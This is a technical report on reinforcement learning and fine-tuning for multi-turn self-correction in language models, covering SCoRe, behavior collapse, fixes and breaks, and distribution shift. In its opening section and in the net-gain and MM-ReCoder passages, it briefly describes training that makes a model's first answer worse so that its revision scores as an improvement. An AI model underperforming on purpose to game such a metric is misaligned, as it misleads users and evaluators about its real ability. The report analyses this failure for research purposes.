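# Behavior collapse and reward shaping in reinforcement learning for multi-turn self-correction

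## How two-attempt self-correction is trained and measured

In self-correction, a language model answers a question, reads its own answer and writes a second one meant to be better. Most models do this badly when a user simply asks for it, so several groups have tried to teach it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the best-known early attempt, SCoRe, described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They used Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which later models have long since replaced, so their figures are now more useful for understanding the method than for judging how well models self-correct.

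Training of this kind tends to fail in one of two ways. The model may repeat its first answer or change only the wording, which Kumar and colleagues call behavior collapse. Or training may make the first answer worse, so that the second has more room to count as an improvement. This report calls the second failure a weakened first attempt.

### One training episode

An episode in SCoRe contains two attempts, each a complete answer. The model receives a problem, for instance from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and writes a solution. The training program appends a fixed instruction, and the model writes a second solution with the problem, its first solution and the instruction in view. An answer checker then compares the result of each attempt with the known answer and assigns a reward, r1 for the first attempt and r2 for the second. Each reward is 1 if the answer is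 right and 0 if it is wrong. On programming problems, the program must pass every test to receive a reward of 1.

The model receives the same instruction whether its first attempt was right or wrong. The instruction begins with "There might be an error in the solution above", followed by a request to correct the error, "if any", and rewrite the solution. The checker is used only in training. Once the model is in use, there is no correct answer to check against, so the model must decide on its own whether its first attempt needs changing.

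Kumar and colleagues give an example in which their trained model must find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 2. The first attempt correctly replaces the factors with 4, 6 and 8 and multiplies them to get 192, but it gives the remainder of 192 as 1 instead of 3 (7 × 27 = 189). The second attempt reduces the 8 to 1 before multiplying, gets 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, and arrives at the correct remainder of 3. In training, such an episode would have r1 = 0 and r2 = 1. The second attempt does not mention the faulty division. The model used smaller numbers, which made that mistake less likely, and the transcript does not show whether it had found the error.

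### The reinforcement learning involved

In the vocabulary of the field the model is a policy: a rule that assigns a probability πθ(y | x) to every possible answer y to an input x, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Policy-gradient methods change θ so that well-rewarded answers become more probable. SCoRe uses the simplest of them, REINFORCE, in the form that Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, had recommended for language models. They argued that the reward arrives only once an answer is complete, so the whole answer may as well count as a single action. The procedure samples an answer, obtains its reward R, and moves the parameters in the direction

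(R − b) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

The second factor is the direction in which the probability of the sampled answer rises fastest. The first factor determines whether the update follows that direction or the opposite one, and how far it goes. The baseline b is typically an average of past rewards, and subtracting it makes individual steps less erratic without changing the expected direction. If half of all answers so far were right, then b = 0.5, so a right answer has a weight of +0.5 and becomes more probable, while a wrong one has a weight of −0.5 and becomes less probable. SCoRe makes this update for each attempt using that attempt's own reward. The formula does not depend on how an answer was produced, so a second attempt that copies a right first attempt gets the same weight as one that corrects a wrong first attempt.

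A further term holds the model near a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before training. Ahmadian and colleagues write the resulting reward as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [πθ(y | x) / πref(y | x)]

The penalty is called a KL penalty because the logarithm, averaged over the model's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The constant β sets the penalty's strength. Kumar and colleagues generally set β to 0.01. At that setting, an answer that has become a thousand times as probable as before receives a penalty of about 0.07, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Lambert (2025) observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such penalties have become less common in training reasoning models and that many developers now switch them off.

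Training data are on-policy when the current version of the model has produced them. For two attempts this means

y1 ∼ πθ(· | x),  y2 ∼ πθ(· | x, y1, p)

where p is the instruction and the sign ∼ means "sampled from". The alternative is a stored collection of answers from an earlier version or from another model. In the usual training of chat models, as Lambert describes it, one prompt and one answer make up a whole episode, and the answer has no influence on the next prompt. Here it has. The first attempt is part of the input to the second, so every update that alters the first attempts also alters the mistakes that the second attempts have to deal with. A stored collection cannot keep up with that.

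Reward shaping, finally, means adding a term to the reward in order to steer training towards some behavior that the plain reward does not single out. SCoRe's version is a progress bonus, which replaces the second attempt's reward by

r2 + α(r2 − r1)

with α = 10 in the published runs. The bonus is positive when a wrong answer becomes right, negative when a right one becomes wrong, and zero otherwise.

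### Fixes, breaks and the net gain

The obvious measurements are the accuracy of the first attempt and the accuracy of the second. Their difference, second minus first, is the net gain. It has two components: fixes, the share of all problems that go from wrong to right, and breaks, the share that go from right to wrong. Problems whose status stays the same cancel out, so

net gain = fixes − breaks

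Results for Gemini 1.5 Flash before any training for self-correction show why it matters to measure fixes and breaks separately. On 500 held-out MATH problems, the model got 263 (52.6%) right at the first attempt and 207 (41.4%) at the second. It changed 79 right answers to wrong ones (15.8% of all problems) and 23 wrong answers to right ones (4.6%), which accounts for the full drop of 11.2 percentage points.

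Put differently, it spoiled 30% of its right answers and repaired about 10% of its wrong ones. These rates have different denominators from fixes and breaks, and the two kinds of figure are easy to mix up. Kumar and colleagues do so themselves in a sentence that gives repairs as a share of the wrong first answers and damage as a share of all problems. The rates are useful all the same, because they show what a model needs in order to profit from revising. If a1 is first-attempt accuracy, q the share of wrong answers repaired and p the share of right answers spoiled, then

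net gain = (1 − a1)q − a1p

Given how often the untrained Gemini corrected its wrong answers, revision would have improved accuracy only if the model had changed fewer than 9% of its right answers to wrong ones. This condition becomes stricter as first attempts improve, because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones that revision could make wrong.

The fall of 11.2 points could be due to the model, the request, or both. Kumar and colleagues also tried the prompts of Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which the model criticizes its answer and then rewrites it. They ran both kinds of request with Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

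| Untrained model and request | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixes | Breaks | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH, SCoRe's instruction | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% | −11.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH, Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% | −1.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, HumanEval, SCoRe's instruction | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, HumanEval, Self-Refine | 53.7% | 52.5% | 9.8% | 11.0% | −1.2 |

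On MATH, then, a different request removed most of the loss. On HumanEval, the untrained model gained 3 points with SCoRe's instruction, though that is only five problems. Other untrained models also lose less. *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on the same 500-problem MATH test, accuracy went from 53.2% to 52.4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 28.7% to 26.6% for Llama 3 8B, and from 76.0% to 76.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. The 11.2-point drop is therefore a poor guide to untrained models in general, and any improvement measured from it looks larger than one measured from no change.

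Two more measurements describe how much the model changes its response, whether or not the change helps. Jiang and colleagues define the answer change ratio as the share of problems on which the second attempt's final answer differs from the first's. It is at least as large as the shares of fixes and breaks combined, because it also counts wrong answers replaced by other wrong answers. For the untrained Gemini on MATH, it must have been at least 20.4%. The edit distance ratio compares the full texts by dividing the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one solution into the other by their combined length, so an exact copy scores 0. Superficial revision, in which a model rephrases every line but keeps its answer, produces a sizeable edit distance ratio and an answer change ratio of zero.

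Net gain alone can be misleading because a model can raise it by doing worse on the first attempt. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) therefore aims for high accuracy on both attempts, because a model should ideally solve the task the first time.

### Revision without outside help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for revision without any external feedback. Several earlier successes did not meet this condition because the experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. That rule prevents breaks, since a correct answer is never revised, so the net gain equals the fixes. When the paper's experiments repeated this procedure on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% and GPT-4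 from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without the correct answers, GPT-3.5 fell to 75.1% after one round of revision and 74.7% after two, and GPT-4 fell to 91.5% and then 89.0%. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, a single round lowered GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 38.1%.

They concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. GPT-3.5 kept its answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and when it did change an answer, it made right answers wrong more often than it corrected wrong ones. At GPT-4's accuracy of 95.5%, a model that corrected half of its wrong answers would still become less accurate overall if it also changed more than about 2.4% of its right answers to wrong ones.

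*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the conclusion. It attributes the failures to biased prompts and random sampling, and reports improvement with neutral wording and a temperature of zero, the setting at which the model always takes its most probable next word. It covers four models and six datasets but gives no error bars. Its objection partly applies to SCoRe's instruction, which suggests a misunderstanding but leaves open whether the answer is wrong. It applies less to Huang and colleagues, who had already tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 at temperature zero with a prompt stating that the answer might be correct or incorrect. After two rounds on GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy went from 91.5% to 90.0%, a difference of three questions in a sample of 200, but Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

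Much of the later work on repeated attempts is not intrinsic either. A program's test results can show the model what went wrong, and even a bare request to try again may reveal that the answer was wrong. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model receives this request only after a wrong answer, and a right answer ends the episode. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tells the model outright that its answer was incorrect. In both cases, the model has to decide only how to revise, not whether to, and it cannot replace a right answer with a wrong one. Models can still repeat their mistakes. Liu and colleagues looked at problems that a model trained with ordinary single-attempt reinforcement learning had failed five times in a row, and in about 70% of them it had given the same wrong answer every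 time.

Models can also correct themselves within a single answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserts errors into a model's chain of reasoning and finds that models, including those without special training in reasoning, often recover before they finish. Measures of fixes and breaks don't apply here because there is no separate first attempt to score.

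*Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RISE, the first substantial effort to train a single model to revise its answers over several attempts. RISE has the model make a series of attempts, adds a better answer from either a stronger model or the best of the model's own samples, and fine-tunes on the result with greater weight on higher rewards. After each attempt, the model receives a message that its answer is incorrect and a request for another. In tests without a checker, it receives this message even after correct answers, so the message carries no information about correctness. Llama 2 7B, trained with help from a stronger model, scored 37.3% on GSM8K at the first attempt and 55.0% by majority vote over five successive attempts. Much of that increase comes from the voting, since a majority vote over five independent first attempts reached 51.0%. Mistral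 7B, trained only on its own samples, scored 39.5% with five successive attempts, below the 44.4% it scored with five independent ones.

SCoRe followed in September 2024 and appeared at ICLR in 2025. Kumar and colleagues did without the stronger model. They found that supervised examples of corrections mostly taught the model not to change its answers, so they used on-policy reinforcement learning instead. They report a net gain of 4.4 points on MATH. Plain reinforcement learning over two attempts had not been enough, because the model soon stopped changing its answers. Jiang and colleagues saw the same on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the answer change ratio dropped sharply during training.

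*MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains models to write the program behind a given chart, reports both failures. Under one training scheme, the model repeated its first output in 63% of cases and improved by an average of 0.05%. Under another, even a small bonus for improvement led to extremely poor first attempts.

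## Why training on examples of corrections teaches models to leave answers alone

Supervised fine-tuning is a cheaper way to change a model's behavior than reinforcement learning. Developers collect examples of what they want and train the model to reproduce them. For self-correction, each example contains a problem x, a first attempt y1, an instruction p and a good second attempt y2, and training increases

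log πθ(y2 | x, y1, p)

In the REINFORCE update, every stored second attempt has a weight of +1. The developers have already discarded the bad revisions, so none of them gets a negative weight. The model therefore has only good revisions from which to infer when an answer needs revising.

### Two sources of corrections

Kumar and colleagues tried this approach before turning to reinforcement learning. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer each MATH problem twice, as in the episodes described above, and built two datasets from its answers.

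The first approach follows STaR, a 2022 method in which a model trains on its own successful reasoning. It keeps only episodes in which the second attempt corrected a wrong first attempt. The untrained model made such corrections on only 4.6% of the test problems, so at a similar rate about one episode in twenty would be kept. Kumar and colleagues ran three rounds of collecting episodes and training on them.

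The other dataset, Pair-SFT (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning), avoids the scarcity by pairing a wrong answer with a right one, as if the model had revised the first into the second. It is adapted from a 2023 method that trained a separate model to make the corrections, but Kumar and colleagues used a single model and a single round.

Neither dataset contains a correct first attempt, so neither has an example of leaving a correct answer alone. Kumar and colleagues therefore made a second version of each that adds examples in which both attempts are correct.

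| Training data | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixes | Breaks | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% | −11.2 |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% | −14.2 |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% | +0.4 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% | +1.8 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

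### What the models learned from each dataset

Plain STaR made revision worse. On the 500 test problems, the trained model changed 98 right answers to wrong ones, up from 79 before training, and corrected 27 wrong answers, up from 23. Every example in its training data replaces a wrong first answer with a different one, so a model can fit the data by always changing its answer, without checking anything.

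Pair-SFT complicates this explanation. Its data have the same bias, yet breaks fell from 15.8% to 3.6%. Kumar and colleagues don't say why the two datasets had such different effects, but the way they made the pairs suggests a reason. The model wrote each right answer without seeing the wrong one it was paired with. Unless the pairing favored similar answers, the wrong answer gives little information about the right one beyond what the problem gives. The model can then predict the second attempt about as well by ignoring the first and solving the problem again, and a model that solves the same problem twice will often reach the same answer.

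Pair-SFT taught the model little about correcting mistakes. The trained model's net gain is 13 points better than the untrained model's, but 12.2 of those points come from breaking fewer correct answers. The trained model fixed 27 answers and broke 18, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Adding right-to-right examples removed most of STaR's breaks but also halved its fixes, leaving 13 fixes and 11 breaks. In Pair-SFT it removed both entirely. Some examples now call for a change and others don't, and nothing in the input marks which is which, so the model has to judge the first attempt itself. If it can't, and 60% of the examples keep the answer, it fits the data best by giving a probability of about 60% to keeping the answer on every problem. Kumar and colleagues tested at temperature zero, so the model could then keep the answer every time. They do not report the proportion of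 right-to-right examples, so this is only a possible explanation of why Pair-SFT made no fixes or breaks.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the two kinds of example separately on Llama 2 7B, an older and much weaker model. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, training on wrong-to-right examples alone produced a model that changed 98.9% of its wrong answers and 98.7% of its right ones. It had learned to give the opposite answer, and its accuracy fell from 58.8% on the first attempt to 41.5% on the second. Training on right-to-right examples alone produced a model that almost never changed its answer, and its accuracy was 53.8% on both attempts.

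A mixture worked much better. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 74.0% between attempts, and the model corrected 57.8% of its wrong answers while changing 16.3% of its right answers to wrong ones. The best results came when about 40% of the examples were right-to-right. Mixed data therefore does not always lead to collapse, at least when the correct answers come from the dataset and the model still has much to learn from them, as was the case here. Wrong-to-right examples do not always lead to indiscriminate changes either. On the word problems of GSM8K, where ruling out one number does not reveal the right one, they raised accuracy from 33.1% to 42.2% between attempts.

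### How much the text changes

Kumar and colleagues also compared the two attempts using the edit distance ratio. The untrained Gemini sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution. After training on STaR or Pair-SFT data, the model often made no edits, and most of the edits it did make were small. The pattern of edits was similar on training problems and new ones for STaR but differed for Pair-SFT, which suggests that the editing learned from Pair-SFT did not carry over well to new problems.

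These measurements fit the versions with right-to-right examples better than plain STaR. Plain STaR's fixes and breaks add up to 25%, so it must have changed the final answer on at least a quarter of the problems rather than simply repeating its answers. That is still consistent with the measurements, since changing one number is enough to turn a right solution into a wrong one.

Some models already tend to repeat their answers before any training in self-correction. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* found that when the second attempt was wrong, Qwen2.5-1.5B without such training had left its program almost unchanged in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Supervised examples therefore have to overcome a small model's existing tendency to copy.

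### Stored mistakes and new mistakes

Even if supervised training taught the model to make real corrections, the stored first attempts would still go out of date as the model's own mistakes changed. Such a mismatch between training data and later use is called distribution shift.

Kumar and colleagues tested the Pair-SFT model at intervals during training. They had it revise a fixed set of first attempts by the original model and, separately, first attempts it had just written itself. As training went on, the model became better at correcting the fixed attempts, with a slight improvement even on problems outside the training data. Over the same period, it became substantially worse at correcting its own attempts.

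The programming results show the same contrast. In one test, MBPP-R, a model repairs faulty programs written by PaLM 2, another Google model. Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's score from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the Pair-SFT model revised its own programs on HumanEval, it fixed seven and broke ten, a net loss of 1.8 points. Before this training, the model had gained 3.0 points from revising. These counts are small, and HumanEval differs from the training problems. However, SCoRe used the same training problems and gained 12.2 points on HumanEval, so the change of problems alone is unlikely to explain Pair-SFT's result.

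Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether storing a wider range of mistakes would solve this problem. They used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. For each training example, they inserted a wrong step into a correct solution, then announced the mistake and gave the correct step. The models were trained on the announcement and the correction but not on the wrong step, so that they would not learn to make the error. This setup involves correction within one answer rather than between two attempts, but the question about stored mistakes is the same.

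For the test, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off immediately after an error and let the model continue. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B recognized 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of errors that had arisen naturally in a version of the model trained on correct solutions. In multiplication, when they drew 10,000 inserted errors for each of 100 natural ones, the exact natural error turned up in more than 95% of cases for every model, so the range of inserted errors was not the problem there. A plausible explanation is that a natural error is a step the model considers likely, while an inserted one is usually unlikely, so a model can learn to notice unlikely steps and still miss its own mistakes. On multiplication, Qwen recognized 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%, and when it announced a mistake without correcting it, it almost always wrote the same wrong step again.

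This finding calls for some caution about one of the better results for supervised training, reported in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025). The benchmark measures a "blind spot", the tendency of models to miss errors in their own answers that they would correct in a user's message. Fine-tuning on examples of errors and corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. But the benchmark inserts the errors into the model's answer, so the improvement may not carry over to mistakes the model makes on its own.

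Another way to avoid the shift is to keep the first attempts from changing. Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025), in *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, trained Phi-3-mini on its own corrections to factual questions. When a frozen copy of the original model wrote the first answers, first-attempt accuracy stayed at 29.4% and the best second-attempt accuracy was 37.4%, with or without right-to-right examples. When the model being trained also wrote the first answers, the best first-attempt accuracy rose to 39.2% and the best second-attempt accuracy to 39.4%. Training on corrections had improved the first attempts so much that revising them added very little. Qwen2.5-1.5B did not benefit from revision in either setup. The scoring may somewhat overstate second-attempt accuracy, since it counts an answer as right if the reference answer appears anywhere in it.

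### Why new data cure the shift but not the collapse

On-policy training removes the mismatch because the current model writes the first attempts. Collapse depends instead on which second attempts the training favors. Repeating a right answer counts as a success just as correcting a wrong one does, and it is easier to learn. This is still true when the current model writes the first attempts, so reinforcement learning on fully on-policy data can also collapse.

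Kumar and colleagues also replaced REINFORCE with STaR in the second stage of SCoRe, starting from a model that the first stage had already trained to revise. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points between attempts instead of 4.4, reaching 58.4% instead of 64.4%. The good starting point helped, but training only on successful examples still taught revision less well than reinforcement learning did.

Later work found similar limits. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), which concerns the correction of false statements, 1,000 to 3,000 steps of supervised training raised the rate of successful corrections by only about 2–4%, an improvement that reinforcement learning achieved comparatively easily. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B was trained on examples that began off topic, acknowledged the error and then answered properly. The more of these examples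 the training data contained, the more often the model started again, but its new attempts were no more successful.

Supervised methods have done better when they supply information that STaR and Pair-SFT lack. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur et al., 2026) also mixes corrections of wrong answers with rewritten right ones, but a phrase before each second attempt indicates whether the first was right, so the model doesn't have to guess. Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 6,000 of its own revisions increased the benefit of revising on a competition mathematics test from 1.1 to 5.0 points. The model is also told during the test whether its first answer was right, so this is not intrinsic self-correction.

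Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, show that stored data can work too, if training weights each episode by how well it went. They collect episodes from a fixed model, which is told after each wrong answer that it was wrong and stops after a right one. Each episode's weight is proportional to exp(R/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The return R is d^(L−1) if the model succeeds on attempt L and 0 if it never does, minus a penalty for repeated answers. In theory, weighting whole episodes this way gives the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, if the model is flexible enough to represent it. In practice, they train only on the last attempt of each episode, since the earlier ones were wrong, and report results equal to or better than those of multi-turn reinforcement learning. Their model never has to decide whether to keep a right answer, which is the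 decision on which STaR and Pair-SFT failed.

*ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to decide whether to revise its answer. After each answer, the model either stops or produces a special marker and revises. The training data contain a preferred and a rejected continuation, with stopping preferred after a right answer and revising preferred after a wrong one. A preference loss raises the probability of the preferred continuation relative to the rejected one, so the model also learns from examples of what not to do. When Lee and colleagues removed this loss and kept only the supervised part, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K fell by 10.3 points.

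ReVISE did less well in the comparison in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with ReVISE improved from 34.6% accuracy on the first attempt to 41.2% on the second, with 11.3% fixes and 4.9% breaks. Ordinary supervised training on one-attempt and two-attempt examples produced almost no revision, with 1.4% fixes and 1.2% breaks, but that model scored 44.2% on its first attempt, more than the ReVISE model reached on its second. On HumanEval, which was not part of the training, revision lowered the accuracy of a ReVISE-trained DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B from 23.8% to 19.0%.

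## Why reinforcement learning also settles on repeating the first answer

Kumar and colleagues also ran ordinary on-policy reinforcement learning over two attempts, without SCoRe's additions. They rewarded only the second attempt, and each update changed only the probability of the second attempt given the problem and the first attempt. Because they didn't train the first attempt directly, they expected the net gain to grow.

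Both attempts became more accurate, but the difference between them stayed the same, and the model soon changed its answer much less often. The first attempt improved because the same parameters produce both answers, so whatever the model learns about solving problems in its second attempt is also available in its first. *MM-ReCoder* reports the same side effect in chart-to-code training, where updates to the second output alone also improved the first.

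Jiang and colleagues saw the answer change ratio fall just as quickly when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on two direct attempts. It also fell when they modified their own method, which revises only after a detected error, so that the model revised every time. Yet their model's accuracy on the 500 MATH problems, averaged over 32 samples per problem, still rose from 62.1% on the first attempt to 64.0% on the second, and Llama 3 8B's rose from 33.3% to 35.4%. The few remaining changes therefore corrected more answers than they spoiled, so a low answer change ratio does not by itself mean that revision has become useless.

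At least four factors could explain why training suppresses changes: the rewards for a good first answer, the reward initially lost by revising, the narrowing of the model's output, and the shortage of successful corrections.

### A good first answer earns as much as a good correction

Kumar and colleagues' own explanation is that two quite different policies can earn full reward on the training problems. One repairs wrong first attempts. The other answers correctly at once and then repeats itself. In the notation used earlier, where q is the share of wrong answers repaired and p the share of right answers spoiled, second-attempt accuracy is

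a2 = a1 + (1 − a1)q − a1p

With p = 0, this equals 1 if the model repairs every mistake (q = 1) or if its first attempt is always right (a1 = 1), whatever the value of q in the second case. The two policies differ only on new problems. If first-attempt accuracy there is 60%, a model that repeats its first answer stays at 60%, while one that has learned to repair mistakes can go higher.

The training runs were long enough for a model to learn many of the answers. SCoRe's published settings for MATH are 3,000 steps with a batch size of 512, on 12,000 problems. If each item in a batch is one episode, the model trained on each problem about 128 times.

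Kumar and colleagues compare this to a difficulty in meta-learning, where a model trains on many small tasks so that it can later pick up a new one from a few examples. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, describe a model that must estimate how far an object in a picture has turned from its standard position. Each task concerns one object and comes with example pictures that reveal the standard position. If training covers only a small number of objects, the model can memorize all their standard positions and ignore the examples. It then does well in training and fails on an unfamiliar object. Yin and colleagues define complete memorization as

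I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ) = 0

Here, I is mutual information, D is the set of examples for the task, x* is the new input, and ŷ* is the model's prediction. The equation means that, given the input and the model's parameters, the examples do not affect the prediction.

Memorization is a danger when tasks are *not* "mutually exclusive", but the SCoRe paper mistakenly associates it with tasks that are. Yin and colleagues use the term for tasks that no single model can solve without looking at the examples, for instance because the experimenters shuffle the labels from task to task. The corrected condition suits the comparison better, since every mathematics problem has a fixed answer that a model can learn to give directly.

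The comparison is inexact because a memorizing meta-learner ignores its examples, whereas a model that copies its first attempt depends completely on that attempt. In both cases, though, training never makes the intended skill necessary.

Equal rewards do not explain why the model stops changing its answers so soon. The rewards are exactly equal only when the model gets every training problem right at the first attempt. Early in training many first attempts are still wrong, and a model that could repair them would earn more reward than one that could not. Equal rewards better explain the later stages. At 60% first-attempt accuracy on the training problems, perfect repair would add 40 points to the second attempt's score, but at 95% it would add only 5, so a model that has stopped revising by then has little to gain from starting again.

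### Changing an answer costs points at the start

Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash changed a correct first answer to a wrong one on 15.8% of problems, and a wrong first answer to a correct one on only 4.6%. It could therefore gain 11.2 points of second-attempt accuracy immediately by repeating every first answer, without getting better at mathematics or at telling right answers from wrong ones.

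The model can also gain this reward gradually during training. If it repeated its first answer on a random tenth of the problems and revised the rest as before, it would gain about 1.1 points on average, and the next tenth would add the same. Improving repair is harder, because the model must find right answers to problems it has just got wrong. Doubling the number of repairs would have added only 4.6 points.

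The individual episodes tell against change as well. Of the 102 test answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, 23 ended up right. Some wrong answers also gave way to other wrong answers, so at most 22.5% of all changed answers were correct. With a baseline near the average second-attempt reward of 0.41, REINFORCE would have given a negative weight to more than three quarters of the changes. (These are test results at temperature zero. Training samples at temperature 1, so the proportions there will have differed somewhat.)

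Qwen2.5-1.5B is hard to explain this way. Before training, never changing an answer would have raised its accuracy by only 0.8 points, yet its answer change ratio also collapsed. Part of the reason may be that as first attempts improve, a model can spoil a smaller share of its right answers before revising lowers its accuracy. At 53.2% first-attempt accuracy, a model that corrects 10% of its wrong answers breaks even if it spoils 8.8% of its right ones. At 62.1%, where Qwen ended up, the limit is 6.1%. Revising that barely lowers accuracy at the start can therefore lower it clearly during training, even if the model gets no worse at revising.

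Before training for self-correction, Gemini 1.0 Pro gained 3.0 points on HumanEval by revising its answers. If collapse is caused by the accuracy that revising initially loses, this model should keep revising for longer under ordinary two-attempt training than the model trained on MATH did. Kumar and colleagues do not report this test.

Models trained only on first attempts also provide some evidence. After such training, Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 2.4 points between attempts (from 61.8% to 59.4%), compared with 11.2 before. Most of its loss disappeared even though it had received no reward for a second attempt, most likely because it changed its answers less often. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 0.8 points between attempts and Llama 3 8B scored the same on both.

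### Training narrows the range of answers

Reinforcement learning moves probability towards answers that earned a reward, and a model often ends up with one strongly preferred answer to each question. Liu and colleagues argue that this alone makes repetition likely. If q(y | x) is the probability of answer y to question x, two independent samples agree with probability

Coll(q) = Σ q(y | x)²

where the sum runs over all possible answers. This is the collision probability. It has a lower limit that depends on the entropy H(q) = −Σ q(y | x) log q(y | x), a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability:

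Coll(q) ≥ exp(−H(q))

The bound holds because the collision probability is the average of q(y | x) over answers the model samples, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which here is −H(q).

Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Its entropy is 1.03 nats, so two samples must agree at least 36% of the time, and they actually agree 38% of the time. If training moves the model to 90% on one answer and 10% on another, the entropy falls to 0.33 nats, the lower limit rises to 72%, and the actual rate of agreement rises to 82%.

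Liu and colleagues compared published models before and after single-attempt reinforcement learning, measuring the share of answers in a series of attempts that were new. For every pair, this share was lower after training. The algorithms in their comparison are all policy-gradient methods. PPO uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the average reward of several answers to the same question. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO.

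| Training algorithm | Original model | New answers before training | New answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| PPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| Dr. GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| GRPO | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 34.0% | 24.3% |

The table shows that the effect is not limited to one algorithm or to small models. It does not show which algorithm does the most damage, because the models also differ in size and training data.

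They used PPO to train their own single-attempt model, which gave the same wrong answer all five times in about 70% of its failures. In one example, the letters of the alphabet take values from a repeating pattern, and the model must find a missing value from the total for the word "numeric". Before reinforcement learning, the model revised its reading of the pattern from one attempt to the next. Afterwards, it matched the letters to the pattern incorrectly, solved X − 3 = −1, and wrote out the same derivation four more times. The more varied attempts before training had also failed to find the answer.

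The bound assumes that each attempt is an independent sample from one fixed distribution, as if the model could not see its earlier attempts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. Under that assumption, only a very narrow distribution would produce their result. If all the failed problems were alike, the most likely wrong answer would need about 93% of the total probability of wrong answers, since 0.93 to the fifth power is about 0.70.

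### The effect of seeing the earlier answer

In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the repetition independent sampling explains. They showed each of two models a wrong answer it had given and asked it to check and correct the answer, without indicating whether it was right. For comparison, they drew 24 independent answers to the same problem and counted how often the same wrong answer came up. They did not change the models' parameters. Two wrong programs counted as the same answer if they produced the same output on the failed tests.

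| Model and test | Repeats with the answer in view | Repeats expected from independent samples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 73.4% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench | 66.8% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, MBPP+ | 85.0% | 38.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B, MATH-500 | 65.0% | 23.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B, LiveCodeBench | 47.1% | 10.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, MBPP+ | 78.9% | 44.8% |

The models repeated their first answers between 1.8 and 4.5 times as often as expected under independent sampling. A narrow distribution can't be the whole explanation, because the two columns would then roughly agree. Something about having the answer in view makes repetition more likely.

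When Qwen3-8B was told only that an earlier attempt at a MATH problem had failed, it gave the same wrong answer 12.4% of the time and a right one 53.0% of the time. When it also saw the attempt, it repeated the wrong answer 51.6% of the time and was right only 30.9% of the time. Seeing the attempt can help, though, particularly with programs, which a model can edit. On MBPP+, it raised Olmo's share of right answers from 59.1% to 68.5%.

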